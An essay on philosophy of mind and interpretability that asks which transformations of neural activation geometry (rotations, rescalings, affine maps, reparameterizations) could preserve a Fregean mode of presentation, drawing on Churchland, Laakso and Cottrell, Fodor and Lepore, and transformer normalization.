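# Which transformations of activation geometry preserve a mode of presentation

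## What is a mode of presentation, and how could geometry supply one?

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of an object. The idea comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who used it in 1892 to solve a puzzle about names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is an astronomical discovery. If a name had no meaning beyond its bearer, the two sentences would mean the same thing and nobody could learn anything from the second. Frege concluded that the two names share a *reference*, the thing they stand for, but differ in *sense*, the mode in which they present it.

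Frege was thinking of people and languages. A later proposal applies his idea to neural networks. It holds that two ways of representing Venus differ in their geometry, that is, in where a network's internal states sit relative to one another. But the same network can be written down with many different geometries, so anyone looking for senses in the geometry has to decide which geometric differences matter.

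### Telling senses apart

The usual test for a difference of sense is Frege's constraint: if a rational thinker can believe one thought while doubting another, the two differ in sense. Salmon (2006), in *The Resilience of Illogical Belief*, credits the name to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer and gives the reasoning for the test. Someone who believes that y is bright and disbelieves that z is bright takes y and z to be two things. If that person is rational, they must be thinking of y and z in different ways, even if y and z are the same planet. Salmon defends a qualified version of the principle but rejects Frege's theory of content, so one can accept the test without accepting that theory. For Salmon, what a person believes about Venus contains Venus itself, and the ways of thinking of it are not part of what is believed.

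The test for a difference in sense applies only to thinkers who understand both sentences and reflect on them properly. Speaks points out in *Individuating Fregean sense* that two German sentences do not differ in sense merely because someone who knows no German is unsure whether both are true. People who are drunk, tired or distracted can also be unsure of very simple things. Two representations of one object form a Frege pair if a thinker who meets these conditions could fail to recognise that they represent the same object.

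The test has a gap, though. Suppose a modern reader wants to know whether their own uses of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in sense. The reader knows the identity and can't doubt it, so they consider someone who lived before the discovery and could. But that person's uses are evidence about the reader's only if they have the same senses. Speaks argues that dropping this requirement leads, on plausible assumptions, to the absurd result that every sentence differs in sense from itself. If we keep it, the test needs an independent standard for sameness of sense. This is a good reason to be interested in a geometric account, which would offer a standard that doesn't refer to what anyone believes or doubts.

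A sense has to belong to a particular use of a name, not to its spelling. In an example of Saul Kripke's that Speaks discusses, Peter hears the name "Paderewski" used once for a pianist and once for a statesman, and wonders whether they are the same man. They are, so the word and the referent are the same both times, yet Peter can still learn something from "Paderewski is Paderewski". Assigning senses to uses suits language models, since they compute a new internal state for each occurrence of a word.

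### What sense is supposed to explain

Sense is finer-grained than reference, because many senses can go with one object but each sense goes with at most one. So anyone who thinks of something twice in the same way has thought of the same thing twice. This finer distinction helps explain what people do and conclude. In *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?*, Heck imagines John running up to a woman and hugging her, partly because he believes that she is Susan. She is also Sarah, which John does not know, and believing that she was Sarah might not have moved him to hug her. In another of Heck's cases, a listener knows one man both as John and as Jack without realising it. On hearing "John has gone fishing", the listener comes to believe that John has gone fishing but not that Jack has.

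Modes of presentation also affect which inferences a thinker can draw directly. A thinker can infer that some planet is bright from "Hesperus is bright" and "Hesperus is a planet" alone. If the second premise is "Phosphorus is a planet" instead, the thinker also needs the premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Frege also held that several thinkers can share a sense. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, recounts Frege's comparison with a telescope pointed at the moon. The moon is the reference, the image inside the telescope is the sense, which any number of observers can use, and the image on each observer's retina is a private idea. Heck disputes one use Frege makes of this, arguing that communication can succeed without giving the hearer the same thought the speaker had. If Heck is right, being shareable is less central to sense than explaining action is, and a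 geometry peculiar to one network could still fill part of the role of a sense.

### Activations, distances and angles

A layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers for each input, one number per unit. This list is an *activation*. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and D numbers fix a point in a space of D dimensions, so every input puts the layer at some point of its space. Between two such points x and y there is a distance, and the arrows that run to them from the origin (the point where every unit reads zero) form an angle θ:

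$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}, \qquad \cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. For example, the points (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 5 apart, and the arrows to them from the origin form a right angle. A *direction* is the way an arrow points, regardless of its length. Researchers use both arrows from the origin to an activation and arrows from one activation to another. Adding the same list of numbers to every activation changes the first kind but not the second.

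Neuroscientists describe brains in the same terms. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit treat a brain region's response to each stimulus as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and record the distance between every pair of points in a table. Researchers can use these tables to compare a brain with a computer model without matching neurons to units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit also hold that the geometry of the points defines the nature of the representation.

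*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, defines the geometry of a concept as the path that the average activation traces when that concept varies and everything else stays fixed. The shapes can be quite simple. A gripper that is either open or shut might give two points, a distance might give a curve, and the angle of the wrist might give an arc.

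All of this geometry belongs to what philosophers call the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, rather than to its *content*, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. The distinction matters here because many properties of a vehicle have no bearing on its content. A map printed with south at the top, or at half the size, still shows the same place in much the same way.

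### The geometric proposal

Schüle observes that a single activation is just a list of numbers and becomes meaningful only in relation to other points in the space. The geometric proposal turns this into a criterion: two states present an object in the same way when they stand in the same spatial relations to the states around them. Its best-known predecessor is the philosopher Paul Churchland's theory, in which distance between activations carries content. Schüle compares such spaces with Frege's account and finds shared properties, but does not claim that the spaces are Fregean senses.

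But "spatial relations" can mean very different things. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) treats a sense as a way of arriving at a meaning and places these ways in a space of their own. Two senses differ when they lie in disconnected parts of that space. Connectedness is a much looser property than distance, because stretching a space without tearing it changes the distances but not which parts are connected. So two people could agree that sense is geometric and still disagree about nearly every case.

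Taken literally, the distance version is also very strict inside a single network. In D dimensions, a point's distances to D + 1 points in general position determine its location, so two activations with the same distances to enough other activations are identical. Since a word's activation changes with its context, a speaker who said "Hesperus" in two sentences would count as thinking of Venus in two ways. A workable version needs to allow some difference in distances or use a coarser relation.

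Philosophers also dispute whether there are modes of presentation for geometry to supply. Millikan, in *Images of Identity*, doubts that thought has them. In her view, the answer depends on how a mind marks that two of its representations are of the same object. It could use duplicates of one symbol, synchrony, or several other methods, and at least one of these would make the notion of a mode of presentation untenable. Others accept modes of presentation but count them as vehicles of thought. Beck (2013), in *Sense, Mentalese, and Ontology*, describes a dispute between Fregeans and philosophers such as Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, who build on Jerry Fodor and identify modes of presentation with symbols in a language of thought. Frege's constraint also concerns rational thinkers with beliefs, and Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even frontier models have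 beliefs or intentions. The question of which transformations preserve a mode of presentation therefore arises only if a network has something that plays the role of one and its geometry carries it.

### Rotating, stretching and bending a square

A square has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). A *transformation* is a rule that moves every point of the plane, and only reversible ones matter here.

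Rotating a square with sides of length 1 leaves its sides at length 1 and its diagonals at √2. Doubling its size changes these lengths but keeps the ratio of diagonal to side at √2. Stretching the plane to three times its width turns the square into a rectangle. The ratio of diagonal to side is no longer √2, and the diagonals cross at about 37 degrees instead of 90. The sides are still straight, opposite sides are still parallel, and the diagonals still cut each other in half. Moving each point (x, y) to (x, y + x²) bends the plane, so the bottom side becomes a curve and its midpoint no longer lies on the straight line between its ends. The outline is still a closed loop with the same points inside it.

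An *invariant* of a collection of transformations is anything that every transformation in the collection leaves unchanged. The collection is a *group* if it includes the transformation that does nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. Anything should have the same sense as itself, if A has the same sense as B then B should have the same sense as A, and if A has the same sense as B and B has the same sense as C then A should have the same sense as C. The three group conditions guarantee these properties for the relation "some member of the group turns one into the other". Under the proposal, two sets of activations for the same inputs have the same geometry if a single transformation in the chosen group carries each activation in one set to its counterpart in the other.

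*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the groups of transformations researchers use to compare networks, the widest of which is usually the affine group. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) arranges three of these groups in a hierarchy, with isometries contained in similarities and similarities in affine transformations. Adding rotations at the narrow end and smooth reparameterizations at the wide end gives the full list, in which each group contains all the narrower ones.

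| Group | Allowed change | What it keeps | What it newly gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations, with reflections | $x \mapsto Qx$, where $Q^\top Q = I$ | distances, all angles, the origin | the axes, so the role of single neurons |
| Isometries | $x \mapsto Qx + t$ | distances, angles between arrows that join activations | the origin, and angles measured from it |
| Similarities | $x \mapsto sQx + t$, with $s > 0$ | ratios of distances, the same angles, the order of nearer and farther | absolute distance |
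| Affine transformations | $x \mapsto Ax + t$, with $A$ invertible | straight lines, parallels, midpoints, the dimension of flat subspaces | angles, and the order of nearer and farther |
| Smooth reparameterizations | $x \mapsto f(x)$, with $f$ and its inverse smooth | which points coincide, connectedness, closed loops, the dimension of a curved surface | straightness |

Permutations, which only renumber the neurons, are a small subset of the rotations. Invertible linear transformations are the affine transformations without the shift $t$.

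For a theory of sense, the biggest step in the table is probably the one from similarities to affine transformations, because affine transformations can change which neighbour is nearest. The point (1, 0) is nearer the origin than (0, 2), but stretching the plane to three times its width moves it to (3, 0), which is farther away than (0, 2). *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that measures based on the order of distances are unchanged by shifts, uniform scaling and rotations, but not by invertible linear transformations in general. So if presenting Venus as the evening star is a matter of which other states lie closest, such a stretch could change the mode of presentation.

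Yao and colleagues treat the choice of group as part of what a researcher claims about a representation. They note that a larger group leaves fewer quantities invariant, while a smaller one risks treating accidents of the coordinate system as properties of the representation. Both extremes look bad for sense. In two or more dimensions, a smooth reparameterization can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. If every smooth reparameterization is a mere redescription, the only fact left about a finite set of activations is which of them coincide. Invertible linear transformations alone remove nearly as much when a layer has more units than there are inputs. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that all full-rank representations then count as equivalent. At the other extreme, if no transformation is a mere redescription, renumbering a layer's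 neurons gives the network a new mode of presentation of Venus. Which group between these extremes leaves enough geometry invariant to carry a sense, without counting an arbitrary choice of coordinates as part of the content?

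## Why was distance between activations proposed as the carrier of content?

Paul Churchland's theory, *state-space semantics*, proposed that a concept is a position in a network's space of activations, and that two concepts are similar in content to the extent that their positions are close. His main critics, Fodor and Lepore (1999), explain the idea in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* with his own example of recognising faces. Each dimension of the space stands for a property that affects how a face looks, such as the width of the nose. Each face has a position in the space, and faces that look alike lie close together.

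Psychology gives some support to the idea that distance between activations carries content. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that this idea would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. It would also explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others. Like distance, these effects come in degrees.

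Fodor and Lepore first attacked Churchland's theory in 1992. On this theory, your concept of a dog is similar to mine if the two have similar positions in the same space, so we first need to know whether your space and mine are the same. Because the theory is about meaning, the spaces are the same only if their dimensions match in meaning. If the first axis stands for size in your space and ferocity in mine, a value of 0.7 on both doesn't make our concepts similar. The theory therefore relies on sameness of meaning, which it was supposed to explain.

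### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Laakso and Cottrell answer that nobody needs to match the dimensions. If closeness is what carries content, then two networks represent things in the same way when the distances among their points agree, whatever the axes stand for and however many there are. Their method has three steps. Give both networks the same m inputs and record the activations, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ in one network and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ in the other. Within each network, compute the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between every pair of activations, which gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. Then correlate the lists:

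$$r=\operatorname{corr}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

A correlation of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, gives a small example from Laakso and Cottrell's later work. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) represents three things, A, B and C, at activations of 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them at (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances AB, AC and BC are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second. The two sets of distances correlate at 0.91, although the networks have no axis in common.

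Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that learn to name colours. They took 627 colour samples, with readings of each sample at different wavelengths of light, and trained networks to sort them into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they presented the samples in four codes:

- The "real" code gave 12 of the readings as numbers between 0 and 1.
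- The "binary" code wrote the same readings as 96 zeros and ones.
- The "gaussian" code spread each reading over five units as a bump.
- The "sequential" code dropped the readings and gave only the sample's number in the list, one digit per unit. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the list was in order of colour.

They trained five networks on each code, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Correlations between networks with the same code were all above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different codes were above 0.8 for the real, binary and gaussian codes, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential code.

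Some of this agreement was already present in the inputs. Distances between samples in the real and gaussian codes correlated at nearly 1 before any training, so agreement between those networks is unsurprising. The binary code is a better test because its distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the other two codes. After training, the distances between hidden-unit activations correlated much more strongly than that.

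In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used only the real and sequential codes and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, distances between activations in networks of different sizes with the same code correlated at 0.934 on average, for both codes. These distances correlated with the distances among the inputs at only 0.232 for the real code and 0.333 for the sequential code, so the networks had not simply copied the geometry of their inputs. However, distances correlated at only about 0.3 between networks with different codes. Laakso and Cottrell think this is most likely because they trained these networks for less time.

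The low correlation is relevant to a theory of sense. If the two groups of networks gave most samples the same colour names, they agreed about reference while differing in geometry. They could have differed because they presented the colours in different ways or because they had not finished learning, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

The high correlations are better evidence about reference than about sense. Training a network to give five colour names pushes samples with the same name together and samples with different names apart. Any two networks that do this will have fairly similar lists of distances, even if the arrangement of shades within each colour is completely different. Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) treats such clusters as the vehicles of content. On this view, matching distances are sufficient for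 two networks with the same training to share contents, but they aren't necessary, because the same clusters could be arranged differently. Shea assigns content only at the level of reference and says the theory does not account for anything like Fregean sense. Any evidence that distances carry sense therefore has to come from geometry that can still differ when the clusters agree.

Colour may also be an unusually favourable case. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of networks. Across networks that categorise colours, the spatial relations were consistent and matched human judgements of colour. In simple face-recognition networks, the spatial relations could vary between networks, and they sometimes reflected artificial relations between the faces rather than any intuitive similarity.

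### Why stop at similarity transformations?

Shifts, rotations and reflections leave every distance unchanged, and a uniform change of scale doesn't affect the correlation between two sets of distances. So Laakso and Cottrell had in effect chosen a transformation group, the similarity group, before they trained any networks. Churchland adopted their method in 1998, but the criterion that Calvo Garzón quotes from him mentions only rotations, translations and mirror inversions. Read literally, that criterion allows only isometries, so a network with all its activations doubled would count as having a different conceptual organisation.

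Laakso and Cottrell give little argument for ignoring the axes or for keeping ratios of distances. They have a good reason to ignore the axes, because this is how they answer the objection about dimensions. They keep ratios of distances because closeness already carries content in state-space semantics. Someone who doubts that it does can ask why uneven stretches should count as changes in content when rotations do not.

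The choice makes a big difference even in the three-point example. Suppose we triple the activity of the second hidden unit in the two-unit network. B moves from (30, 30) to (30, 90), while A and C don't move. The distances AB, AC and BC are now about 95, 80 and 103, so A and C have gone from the farthest pair to the nearest. The correlation with the one-unit network falls from 0.91 to −0.94. But if we also divided the weights leading out of that unit by three, the next layer would receive exactly the same input as before. It would be odd if rescaling one hidden unit in this way could turn near-agreement in content into near-total disagreement.

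The correlation is also too lenient, because adding the same amount to every distance in a list doesn't change it. Three points spaced evenly along a line have distances 1, 2 and 1, and a triangle can have sides 2, 3 and 2. These lists correlate perfectly, yet no similarity transformation turns the line into the triangle, and in the triangle no point lies between the other two. A perfect correlation therefore doesn't guarantee the same geometry, even up to similarity.

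*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the tables of distances that neuroscientists use to compare brains with models. These tables rest on the same idea. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead researchers about mechanism.

### Similarity cannot do the work of identity

In their 1999 reply, Fodor and Lepore suppose that there is a good measure of similarity in content, and ask what use it would be. They think a theory of meaning should explain when sentences are true, how the meanings of phrases depend on their parts, what a good translation preserves, and why people act as they do. In their view, all of these explanations need sameness of content, and similarity is not enough.

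"Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" only had to stand for something similar to being dead, the sentence might be true while Nixon was comatose on his deathbed but still alive. This is a serious problem for a theory that explains content by distance alone, but less serious for a theory of sense, because a Fregean can let reference determine truth. By 1998 Churchland himself held that a point gets its content partly from its position among other points and partly from its causal relations to the world. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if causal relations fix some contents, they shouldn't fix all of them. A Fregean can reply that causal relations determine which planet a thinker has in mind and the geometry determines how the planet is presented.

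The argument about phrases turns on the fact that similarity isn't *transitive*: A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. In Fodor and Lepore's example, cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not similar to explosions. This falls a little short of what they want to prove. They claim that similarity gets lost when a phrase becomes part of a longer one, and their sentence about a leopard is not part of their sentence about an explosion. (If the meaning of the short phrase really is part of the meaning of the long one, anything similar to the first is automatically similar to part of the second.)

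The failure of transitivity alone is a problem, though, because sameness of sense must be transitive. Suppose two networks count as sharing a mode of presentation when their distances correlate at 0.9 or more. Network 2 could then correlate at 0.9 with both network 1 and network 3, while networks 1 and 3 correlate at only 0.62. Requiring an exact match up to a transformation in the group would restore transitivity, but trained networks almost never match exactly. Shea replies that identity still makes sense as the limiting case, in which the correlation is 1, and that theorists can use similarity to generalise over the cases that actually occur. This reply shows that the notion is coherent, but not that similarity can support the explanations that Fodor and Lepore care about.

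Their argument about action is harder to answer. Someone who wants P, and believes that P requires Q and that they can bring about Q, will normally try to bring about Q. This pattern holds only if the desire and the belief are about exactly the same thing. Wanting a diamond does not make someone who knows the difference buy an imitation, even though imitations are designed to be similar. Inferences about Hesperus also require this sameness. A thinker who thought of two planets in very similar ways still could not combine a premise about one with a premise about the other.

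All of this happens inside a single thinker, so aligning two networks will not help. If we allow small differences in distance to account for context, transitivity fails again. Shea's clusters are a better remedy, because points in one cluster count as instances of the same item, and belonging to the same cluster is transitive. But then two uses are the same because they fall in the same cluster, and distance is only a way of finding the clusters. Many ways of stretching the space would change the distances but leave the clusters intact.

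### Similar in what respect?

Fodor and Lepore also point out that merely similar things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it looks very much like the same landscape without one. Euclidean distance weights differences on all units equally, so a difference that matters enormously to what an animal does next could be tiny compared with differences in the light or the foliage. Shea suggests fixing this by measuring the distance between two activations by how much the difference between them affects the next layer. The network's own processing would then determine which respects count. But this would mean giving up the idea that plain Euclidean distance carries content. A later section discusses whether any distance has a better claim.

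In the second half of their paper, Fodor and Lepore argue that Laakso and Cottrell have answered a different question from the one about dimensions. Each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as hardness or weight, whereas each dimension of Laakso and Cottrell's spaces is a neuron. Laakso and Cottrell show how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but the original question was how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, and nothing guarantees that similar brain states have similar contents. Shea replies that this criticism still assigns a meaning to each hidden unit, which the new method does not. That seems right about the axes, but the step from matching distances to matching contents still needs support, and the only support Laakso and Cottrell give is state-space semantics. They therefore give readers who don't already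 accept that theory no reason to treat the correlations as measuring similarity of content.

One of Fodor and Lepore's examples applies to fewer measures of similarity than they think. Suppose you and I put rocks in the same place on three dimensions, hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light, but you also have a dimension for how alive things are, and you think that rocks are livelier than turtles. Our concepts of a rock are then quite different, even though my whole space fits inside yours. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion of comparing shapes within a shared subspace, but it doesn't apply to correlations computed over the whole space. Your extra dimension changes the distances between rocks, turtles and everything else, so the correlation should fall.

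### Different histories and different referents

All the networks in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments learned from the same 627 samples, though in different encodings. Calvo Garzón objects that this leaves out the most important difference between people, their experience. Fodor and Lepore had called this the problem of *collateral information*: much of what anyone knows about dogs is peculiar to that person, and a shared meaning has to leave that knowledge out somehow.

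Calvo Garzón illustrates the problem with a network that adds two numbers, each between 0.0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1. A network can learn to add all 36 possible pairs from five well-spread examples. Another network might be trained on 14 examples, most of them with sums between 0.2 and 0.4. Calvo Garzón predicts but does not show that two such networks could add equally well but arrange their hidden activations so differently that the distances between activations in one would hardly correlate with those in the other. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs might differ in the same way, though both can tell a dog from a cat. Calvo Garzón concedes that a network trained on a sufficiently unrepresentative set of examples would learn a somewhat different function.

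Learning by one person poses a more serious problem for a theory of sense than differences between people. The breeder and the novice may think of dogs in different ways, but if Heck is right, they can still communicate. Suppose, however, that an astronomer doubts that Hesperus has an atmosphere and later comes to believe it. This is a change of mind only if the astronomer now believes the same thing they doubted before. If learning about Hesperus changes the distances between its activation and those for other planets, and those distances are its mode of presentation, then the astronomer has replaced one thought with another rather than changed their mind.

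Another of Calvo Garzón's arguments starts from the philosopher W. V. Quine's story of a linguist translating an unknown language. The speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist can translate this as "rabbit" or as "99% undetached rabbit part", meaning nearly all of a rabbit, still attached to the rest. If the linguist treats the word for cats and all the other words the same way, both translations fit everything the speakers do. Both also give the words the same relations to one another, so Calvo Garzón expects a network that learned the native sentences to match networks trained on either translation equally well.

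If that is correct, matching distances do not fix reference. Two networks could have identical geometries while one represents rabbits and the other represents large parts of rabbits. A sense is supposed to have at most one referent, so geometry could not be the whole of a sense. Churchland could appeal to causal relations with the world, but Calvo Garzón replies that these do not help, because a rabbit is never present without its parts. This reply is weaker for things that can occur separately. For example, if two networks with the same geometry represented different planets at the same position, causal relations could easily distinguish the planets.

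### What changes when a model learns more words?

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, discuss the problem of learning for models that represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words it occurs with. They distinguish *absolute instability*, a change in a word's position, from *differential instability*, a change in its relative distances from other words. Rotating the whole space changes the words' positions but not the distances between them. Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. They also answer the old objection about dimensions by pointing out that the axes of these models do not stand for meanings.

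Their first experiment used Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long. For each word, they counted which other words occurred within ten places of it, then found its nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar counts. They then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway, set in a café and just under 1,500 words long, and repeated the process. The nearest neighbours of "glass", which occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, changed from words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words like "saucer" and "waiter". The nearest neighbours of "know", which occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story, stayed the same, in the same order, and its similarity to "understand" changed from 0.95231 to 0.95284.

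In the second, much larger experiment, Grindrod and colleagues trained a small neural network called Word2vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, then trained another on the same text plus the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which added 21 million words. The words nearest to "can" hardly changed. "Atomism" appears 9 times in the Wikipedia text and another 662 times in the encyclopedia, and its neighbours changed noticeably, though seven of the nearest ten stayed the same. Word2vec starts from random weights, so some of the changes may not be due to the added text.

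This partially answers the worry about the astronomer. Learning one more fact need not change a well-established word's neighbours. The neighbours of rarely used names change more easily, and a newly learned name is the kind that might turn out to refer to a familiar planet.

These models also show that different measures of "relative position" are preserved by different groups of transformations. Grindrod and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two words at the origin. Unlike Laakso and Cottrell's distances, this angle changes when all the points shift together. In a model based on counts, the origin has a meaning (a word there would never occur near any other), so it may be right to keep it fixed. Grindrod and colleagues also mistakenly state that rotations preserve city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis. The point (1, 0) is at city-block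 distance 1 from the origin, but after a 45-degree rotation its distance is about 1.41.

Finally, Grindrod and colleagues consider the objection that they haven't said how similar two meanings must be for people to understand each other. They suggest that understanding comes in degrees, or that we can find the threshold by seeing when people complain. If you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I dislike, then we only partly understood each other. This is plausible for communication, but Frege's constraint does not come in degrees. A rational thinker either can or cannot believe that Hesperus is bright while doubting that Phosphorus is, and a list of nearest neighbours does not show how different two meanings must be for this to become possible.

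## Which changes to activations leave the network's behaviour unchanged?

Tripling a hidden unit's activity and dividing its outgoing weights by three is one case of a general fact about linear readouts. Let h be an activation, and suppose the next step of the network multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Take any invertible matrix D. Replace every activation h with Dh, and replace W with WD⁻¹, where D⁻¹ undoes D. The next step now computes

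$$(WD^{-1})(Dh)=W(D^{-1}D)h=Wh$$

This is what it computed before, for every input. The rest of the network therefore receives the same numbers, and its behaviour doesn't change.

Distances between activations can change a lot even when the network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a layer with two units puts "Hesperus" at H = (0, 0), "Phosphorus" at P = (0, 3) and "Mars" at M = (2, 0), and the readout W = (1, 1) adds the two units together. Let D = diag(2, ½), which doubles the first unit and halves the second. Changing the readout to WD⁻¹ = (½, 2) compensates for this rescaling, so the outputs stay the same.

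| | Activation before | Activation after | Output before | Output after, new readout (½, 2) | Output after, old readout (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| M | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Before the change, H is 2 from M and 3 from P. Afterwards it is 4 from M and 1.5 from P. So the nearest neighbour of "Hesperus" changes from "Mars" to "Phosphorus", while the outputs stay at 0, 3 and 2. If a mode of presentation depended on nearest neighbours, the two versions of this network would present Venus differently, and no behavioural test could detect the difference.

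The last column of the table shows what happens if the activations move and the weights stay fixed. The output for Phosphorus falls to 1.5 and the output for Mars rises to 4, which reverses their ranking. Researchers do this deliberately when they steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. The positions of activations therefore affect behaviour for a given set of weights, and only a joint change to activations and weights preserves the function.

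Readout weights also transform differently from the arrows between activations. In the example, the arrow from H to P is at 45 degrees to the readout before the change and about 14 degrees after it, although the readout still gives the same result for that arrow. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often compare readout weights with arrows by cosine, because a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. This comparison depends on a choice of lengths and angles that the network's function alone doesn't determine.

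### Where the weights can absorb the change

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes from this algebra that hidden representations are defined only up to invertible linear transformations. But the algebra covers only the readout, which can absorb D⁻¹. An earlier part of the network must also produce Dh instead of h.

Often, no choice of incoming weights can produce the rotated activations. Many networks pass each unit's input through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A quarter turn would move P from (0, 3) to (−3, 0), but a ReLU unit can't output −3. To get those activations, we would have to insert the rotation as a new layer between the ReLU units and the readout, as in Cain's experiments. The enlarged network computes the same function, but the extra layer makes it a different network.

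Allowing new layers also permits too many changes. If we may insert any reversible linear map and undo it afterwards, we may do the same with any reversible nonlinear map. Every smooth reparameterization would then preserve the function, and hardly any geometry would be left. Linear maps are more convenient, because the existing readout can absorb the inverse, whereas a nonlinear map needs a second new layer to undo it, but it's hard to see why that convenience should matter to content. It seems better to ask which changes can be absorbed by the existing weights before and after the activations. The answer depends on the *reading point*, the place in the network where the researcher records the activations.

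**ReLU units.** Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) proves that rescaling each unit by a positive factor, or renumbering the units, leaves the network's function unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. A negative factor doesn't work, because the unit would have to keep negative numbers instead of positive ones. The stretch in the H, P, M example uses only positive factors, and all three activations are possible outputs of ReLU units, so an ordinary ReLU network can undergo it without a new layer. Smoother functions such as GELU don't scale in this way, and a plain layer of GELU units generally allows only renumbering.

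**The residual stream.** In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, a running list of numbers called the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Most layers normalise the stream before reading it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries:

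$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

A rotation doesn't change the denominator, so rotating the stream simply rotates the normalised result. Every matrix that writes to the stream can absorb the rotation, and every matrix that reads from it can absorb the inverse. (RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but the next matrix can absorb those factors first.)

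A stretch changes the denominator by a different proportion for different activations. Suppose the toy network normalised its activations before the readout. P and M would each give an output of about 1.41, and the point (1, 1) would give 2. After the stretch, the only readout that still gives 1.41 for both P and M is (1, 1), but it gives 1.71 for the third point, so no fixed readout can restore all three outputs. Doubling the entire stream cancels out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula that prevents division by zero, but it doesn't change the ratios of distances.

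LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the average of an activation's entries and then normalises. Karasan (2026) notes in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that this allows only rotations that leave the all-ones direction fixed, along which every entry rises by the same amount. Any other rotation might turn a useful part of the activation into that direction, where LayerNorm would erase it. Adding any amount along the all-ones direction therefore leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the raw distances between activations. Subtracting each activation's average before measuring distances removes this problem.

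An attention head computes how much one word should draw on another from the product q·k, where q is the first word's *query* vector and k is the second word's *key* vector. Queries and keys affect the result only through this product, so the network can apply any invertible matrix to all the keys if it applies the inverse of the transposed matrix to all the queries. If H, P and M from the earlier example are keys and (1, 1) is a query, the same stretch preserves all three products and still swaps the nearest neighbour. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed inner product between keys stays the same under all these changes, so angles and distances between keys are not facts about the model's function.

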